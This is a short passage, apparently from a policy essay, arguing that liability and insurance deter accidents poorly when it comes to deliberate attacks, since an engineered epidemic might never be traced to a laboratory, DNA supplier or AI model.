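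Insurance and liability work better for accidents than for deliberate attacks, because victims have to show who was responsible. Investigators still have not determined where COVID-19 came from. After an engineered epidemic, they might likewise never trace the pathogen to a particular laboratory, DNA supplier or AI model, and a company that expected them to fail would have little reason to fear a lawsuit.
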